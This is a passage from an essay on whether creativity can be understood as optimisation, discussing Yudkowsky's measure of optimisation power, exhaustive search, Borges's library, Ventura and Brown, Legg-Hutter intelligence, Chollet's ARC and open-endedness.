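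Repeated choices are more informative if the ordering has to stay the same. Three drafts make three pairs, which allow eight patterns of choices. Six of these fit a ranking and two are circles like the stamp collector's. A painter who decided by flipping coins would look consistent three times out of four. With ten drafts there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, only 3.6 million of which fit a ranking. She would then look consistent about once in 10 million attempts. Real artists make slips, so a fair test would have to allow for some error.

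Yudkowsky lets preferences depend on the whole history of the world, which removes even this constraint. A painter who prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday might simply prefer changing her mind. To be testable, the thesis has to specify the ordering before the choices it explains, or at least limit how the ordering may change.

Researchers could do this with working artists. Before an artist begins, they would ask her to compare pairs of existing works and rough sketches, and fit a model to her answers, much as the Paris group fitted a formula to people's liking for word pairs. While she works, they would record each pair of drafts she chooses between and use the model to predict her choice. After she finishes, she would repeat the first comparisons, and they would fit a second model.

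Surprisal is a natural score for these predictions, with lower totals being better. Over twenty choices between two drafts, a model that gives each draft a 50% chance scores 20 bits. A model that gives one draft an 80% chance each time, and is right on sixteen of the twenty, scores 14.4 bits. If the ranking from before the work predicts her choices about as well as the one from afterwards, most of the ordering was there from the start. If only the later ranking predicts them, the standard probably took shape along with the work, as the poet's might have. It would be strong evidence against the thesis if judges found the results highly creative and neither ranking did better than chance.

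Assigning starting sketches at random would help to separate the optician's patient from the poet. If artists who began with different sketches changed their standards in different directions, the work itself would be shaping what they wanted. The same records could test the claim about critics, by checking whether the praise an artist expects predicts her choices better than her own ranking does. Because people tend to like what they have already chosen, that ranking should be estimated only from works that played no part in making the piece.

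## Trying every possibility: what the question means for intelligence as optimisation

A test like that could show that an artist's choices follow a preference ordering, but following one may not be enough for creativity. No optimiser can find a better answer than a machine that tests every candidate and returns the best, yet hardly anyone would call that machine creative, or even intelligent.

Yudkowsky's measure of how well an optimiser has done, which he sets out in *Measuring Optimization Power*, is

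optimisation power = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post from May 2023, gives the example of someone getting the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the score is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the fraction 2/8 is replaced by the probability of doing at least that well without an optimiser.

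A high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a case where we know in advance that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits would then be evidence that nothing was optimising, even though it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising by accident.

### Ten minutes or ten years

The formula leaves out time and effort, so the machine that tests everything gets the highest possible score. Tim Tyler, a commenter on *Optimization*, made this objection in 2008. He repeated it in a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*: "Exhaustive search wins that contest".

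The person who started the discussion replied that the formula scores outcomes, and a slow machine may never reach one. An AI that is still working through its list when somebody smashes it a year from now will have achieved nothing. Tyler accepted most of this, but pointed out that exhaustive search would then get a different score depending on whether it had ten minutes or ten years. The other man saw no problem with that as long as the score belongs to a particular machine, with its hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm.

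The difference between Tyler's two scores is easy to estimate. The best of *N* candidates picked at random will typically be in about the top 1/*N* of the whole space, so blind search scores roughly log₂ *N* bits. A machine that tests a million candidates a second tests 600 million in ten minutes, which scores about 29 bits, and in ten years it scores about 48. Running it more than half a million times as long adds only 19 bits, because each extra bit requires testing twice as many candidates.

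Exhaustive search is also a problem for Yudkowsky's definition of a creative surprise. If the machine works through an arbitrary list, the best candidate will on average turn up halfway down, after a vast number of bad ones. It ranks first in the preference ordering and low in the search ordering, so it counts as a creative surprise if "low" means late. The commenter's explanation, that such surprises come from a bad search ordering, fits this case much better than the definition does.

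### What efficiency adds

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which he distinguishes from optimisation power alone. In *Optimization* he suggests dividing the bits of optimisation power by the resources used. By that measure, evolution looks stupid despite its results. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from 2008, he estimates that evolution has had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, and says human engineers given as much time and as many experiments would make things overwhelmingly better than living creatures.

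The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense. He preferred a production function, which describes how output changes with each input. Yudkowsky answered that this works only if you can put a value on the inputs and outputs, and that the thousand memories behind an essay are not interchangeable units. But he admitted that his own division was "handwaving". A mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations has the same number of bits per operation as one that gets 80 bits from two trillion, but the second is probably much better designed.

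The arithmetic of blind search shows why division fails. To gain those extra 40 bits, a blind searcher would need about a trillion times as many tests. Subtraction works better:

optimisation power − log₂ (number of candidates tested).

Finding the best of 2⁴⁰ candidates counts as 40 bits, from which the formula subtracts the base-2 logarithm of the number of tests. Exhaustive search tests all 2⁴⁰ candidates, so it scores zero. An engineer who finds the best candidate after 1,000 tests scores about 30 bits. Her score measures how much better her search ordering is than a random one, which is close to what the reader meant by calling creativity "a good search ordering". However, the formula does not include the time she spends thinking between tests.

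It also fails on easy problems. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, pointed out that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to hit if the space slopes smoothly towards it. Another commenter, Toby, compared two tasks with an output of 10 million bits. The first is to produce a string in which no two neighbouring bits are the same. Only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. The second is to produce a pleasant song as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, although the task is much harder. A few lines of code can solve the first task on the first attempt and score higher than any composer, with or without the subtraction.

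Yudkowsky replied that the work is in inventing the short program, which people do here without noticing any effort. A mind that missed the pattern and could only submit strings to be marked right or wrong would find the alternating bits harder than the song. He therefore separates optimisation power from impressiveness. If an obvious program solves a thousand problems, people give no more credit for the solutions than for writing the program. He would compare two spaces by how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches each one well.

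Legg objected that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score, yet nobody would call it a powerful mind. He is clearly right about single problems, which is why Yudkowsky's definition needs the words "cross-domain". Yudkowsky gives the example that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength.

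He also wants any definition of intelligence to "respect the creative shortcut". The rules of chess forbid a player to pluck the opponent's queen off the board, but outside a game such a move may be what the situation needs. A chess program can't find it, however many positions it examines, because it is not among the program's candidates. On this account, creativity is the part of intelligence that reaches a goal through regions others had left out of the search, and the motor car is a good example.

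Exhaustive search could also find such shortcuts if its list included every possible action, so it could meet the requirement of working across domains. It fails the efficiency requirement because no machine could get through that list.

### Borges's library

Ventura and Brown (2024), in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, use this difficulty to argue that creativity can't be direct search. They look at a problem's density, the number of good candidates divided by the total number. Most ways of searching soon succeed when density is high, so nobody needs creativity, but most fail when it is very low.

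Noughts and crosses has 765 positions once you ignore rotations and reflections. In 94 of them the game is over and the first player has won or drawn, so the density is about 12%. If both players move at random, the first player wins or draws about 71% of the time. The density is lower because most of the 765 positions are unfinished games, so Ventura and Brown are wrong to say that it is the first player's chance of avoiding defeat with random moves.

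Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the program Chinook has proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Ventura and Brown think this leaves no room for creativity by computers, which can use the solution, but leaves some for people, who can't follow it.

Ventura and Brown's main example comes from a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages. Each page has 40 lines of 80 characters, and each character is one of 26 letters, a space, a comma or a full stop, so there are 29^1,312,000 books. They estimate what share of these books contain only valid English words.

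1. There are 12,972 five-letter words and 26⁵ = 11,881,376 strings of five letters, so about one string in 1,000 is a word.
2. A sentence of 20 words is valid with probability 0.001²⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰.
3. A book holds about 10,933 such sentences, so its probability is (10⁻⁶⁰)^10,933 = 10^−655,980.

The estimate is rough, since rounding 0.00109 down to 0.001 in the first step changes the answer by a factor of more than 10^8,000. But no such correction would make a blind search feasible, because the search would have to double its running time about 2.2 million times, and most books of valid words would be nonsense anyway.

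Density limits only searchers who ignore the structure of the space, so it doesn't justify Ventura and Brown's conclusion that creativity can't be a search over books, or over artefacts of any kind. You can produce a book of valid words by copying 218,660 words out of a dictionary, which takes a few weeks of typing and never requires you to look at a book that contains a non-word. Even among three-letter strings, where 7.6% are words, an alphabetical search that starts at "aaa" finds "aah" on its eighth try. Toby's alternating bits are another example of a target that is extremely rare but easy to reach.

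### Short programs that run for a long time

Ventura and Brown propose searching for programs instead. They draw on work by Mondol and Brown, who judge an object by the programs that could produce it. A million zeros are trivial, because a short program prints them at once. A record of a million coin flips is random, because only a program about as long as the record can print it. The interesting objects are those that short programs can produce, but only slowly.

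A complete table of the best moves in draughts is one example. A short program can produce it by exhaustive search, stating the rules and working backwards from every finished game, but the program has to run for a very long time. Ventura and Brown also suggest a program that lists candidates and applies a slow test to each. Their standard therefore excludes exhaustive search as a way of finding a good book, but the results of such a search can still rate very highly under it.

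Searching through programs isn't always feasible, either. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the shortest program that prints a typical novel of that length would be about 1.3 million bits long. There are about 10^395,000 programs of that size, far fewer than the books in the library, but blind search is hopeless in both cases. The proposal helps only if a much shorter program can write good novels in general, and somebody would still have to find that program.

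Ventura and Brown see the problem and say the search needs two evaluations, one for artefacts and one for the programs that make them. They say the measures Mondol and Brown suggest are undecidable, so no program can compute them in every case. They also grant that if creative objects score 1 and all others score 0, optimising the score is "exactly equivalent to searching for creative objects". Their argument moves the reduction to another space without refuting it. Yudkowsky had made the same move when he asked how easy it is to find a good algorithm, and so had Wiggins when he treated transformation as a search through whole systems.

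### Is language modelling a creative dead end?

Text generators avoid most of the nonsense in the library. Ventura and Brown accept that models trained to predict text write coherent English, but call language modelling "a creative dead-end". They argue that none of the training texts is new, since they all already exist, and that training teaches a model to produce combinations of what it has seen.

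Both reasons also apply to people. Every book Shakespeare read already existed, and Strassen's method for multiplying matrices combines additions and multiplications that schoolchildren learn. Familiar parts can still make something new and valuable, depending on how they are combined.

The results of 2026 also count against the prediction of a dead end. An unreleased OpenAI model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, and Khanna, Putterman and Song credit AI with the main ideas of their network algorithm. Developers train such systems by reinforcement as well as by prediction, and often connect them to proof checkers, so their success doesn't show what prediction can do alone. But prediction supplied the search ordering that the later training improved, so the claim that it is a dead end is much weaker than it sounded.

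### Ranks and amounts

Measuring the success of a search in any space needs a definition of what counts as doing better. Optimisation power uses only the rank of each outcome, which can give odd results when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and worth 0, 3 and 4. One inventor can get the middle outcome for certain, while another has an even chance of the best or the worst.

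| | Average value | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Even chance of best or worst | 2 | 0.79 bits |

The gamble scores higher although it is worth less on average. To avoid this, you need a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to show how much better one is than another. Only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful, so doubling every number or adding 5 to each leaves the preferences unchanged.

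*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to combine utilities with bits by measuring what share of the default utility, counted from the worst outcome upwards, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With equally likely outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10, the best one scores log₂(15/10) ≈ 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome that is worth −1,000,000 but can never happen raises that score to about 1.58 bits, so the measure depends on the worst outcome even when that outcome is impossible.

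A follow-up three months later listed seven properties that a good measure should have:

- it changes smoothly when the probabilities or utilities do;
- multiplying all the utilities by a positive number makes no difference;
- adding a constant to them makes no difference;
- it is zero if the average utility stays the same;
- it rises whenever the average utility rises;
- its value for a gamble is the average of its values for the possible results;
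- it is interesting and not weird.

The first six properties force the measure to be average utility on a different scale, which adds nothing new and so fails the seventh. Because "interesting" has no exact definition, this does not quite prove that no measure can satisfy the whole list. Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth property. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the default probabilities that would have produced an equally good result on average, so changes that achieve nothing do not count.

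Alex Altair, who has also worked on such measures, thinks that optimisation needs only an ordering. Natural selection moves populations up a ranking without any measure of how much better one creature is than another. An agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another when it has to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of something good and a 60% chance of something better. In creative work, a ranking is enough to recognise a creative surprise after it has happened, but deciding whether a long shot is worth trying requires knowing how much better the result could be, as with Pandora's boxes.

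Other researchers measure the steering itself instead of the result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how much better you can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal, however well or badly, than by guessing at random. This separates exhaustive search from the engineer fairly well, because knowing what she wants helps you predict which candidate she will test next, while knowing what the machine is looking for doesn't help you predict its next candidate. But the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that reliably runs away from cheese can score as highly as one that runs towards it.

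*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that such measures fail when a goal is out of reach, because a mouse looking for cheese it can't get may behave just like one wandering about. An artist with an impossible ambition could look aimless for the same reason. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) returns to efficiency, defining value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource into progress towards its goal. Any exhaustive search of a large space would do badly by that standard.

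### Rewards in every possible world

Some definitions of intelligence don't start from the size of the target. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took well-known informal definitions and turned what they had in common into mathematics. Their own informal version is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

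Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has about a millionth. Simple worlds therefore matter most, but no single skill is enough for a high score.

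In Legg's definition, creativity is a by-product. A new idea counts only for the reward it brings, and an agent that gets the same reward by a dull method is just as intelligent. The formula also does not penalise computation. The ideal agent would consider every environment that fits its experience and every plan it could follow, so the definition ranks something like exhaustive search highest, though no real computer could carry it out.

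Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, identified another weakness in the measure, which is biased unless you restrict the choice of programming language. The length of a description depends on the language, and somebody could design one that describes their favourite environment in one bit. He also proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of the measure, which is a reason to weight environments by how much they resemble the world agents face.

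### Learning new skills

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores well if it starts with little knowledge, gets little practice, and still becomes good at tasks very different from anything it has encountered.

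In his test, ARC, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. On this view, intelligence includes something like creativity, because the solver has to come up with a rule that nobody taught it. But each puzzle has an answer its designer already knew, so the test leaves out the choice of problem, which Csikszentmihalyi thought was the creative part of Kepler's work.

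Exhaustive search did better on ARC than the test's purpose would suggest. The winner of a public 2020 contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. The entries together solved about half, and the designers made later versions harder to solve by exhaustive search. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the original kind of puzzle, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet's formula gives lower scores to systems that need more knowledge or practice, but not to those that need more computing time, so it needs the same correction as optimisation power.

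### New things without end

Hughes and colleagues give novelty a much larger role in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if the observer's current model predicts them less accurately the later they appear, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier products improves the predictions.

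This definition excludes the crudest searches. If a machine prints Borges's library in alphabetical order, its output soon stops being novel, because anyone who has seen a few volumes can predict the next. If it prints the books in random order, its output never becomes learnable. AlphaGo meets the definition for human observers, at least for some years, because its moves surprised professionals who then learned from them.

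AlphaGo also shows that open-endedness doesn't require giving up a fixed goal. Its only goal was to win, but that goal was so far off that pursuing it kept producing new ideas. If a program reached perfect play, it would have no better moves left to discover. Creativity would then be a by-product of optimisation, and a fixed goal would stop producing it once there was no room to improve. Novelty search and this definition have the opposite weakness, because neither distinguishes good new things from bad ones unless the observer adds a preference ordering.

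The mathematical proofs of 2026 cast doubt on whether open-endedness is essential for some kinds of superhuman work, because people supplied the questions and a checker could be used to confirm when the model had finished. Hughes and colleagues could answer that the proofs count as open-ended because they are novel and learnable for mathematicians. But if a system that answers other people's questions qualifies, the definition requires less independence than the term "open-ended" suggests.

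Roko, a commenter on *Optimization*, distinguished optimisation within a fixed description of the world from a process that changes the description as it goes. Yudkowsky replied that new knowledge opens new paths to old goals. People who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes want what candle-makers wanted, though candle-makers didn't know that source existed. Roko answered that the goals can be new too, since a three-year-old can't state most of what adults value, such as fine literature or mathematical elegance. He argued that optimisation works on a known set of states, so it can't describe a wish to discover values you can't yet imagine.

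Yudkowsky's point holds for lighting, but elegance is a harder case. An adult who loves an elegant proof may have found a better way to satisfy a curiosity she already had at three, in which case Yudkowsky is right. But learning mathematics may instead have given her a new thing to want, and then no ordering she held as a child would have led her to look for it.
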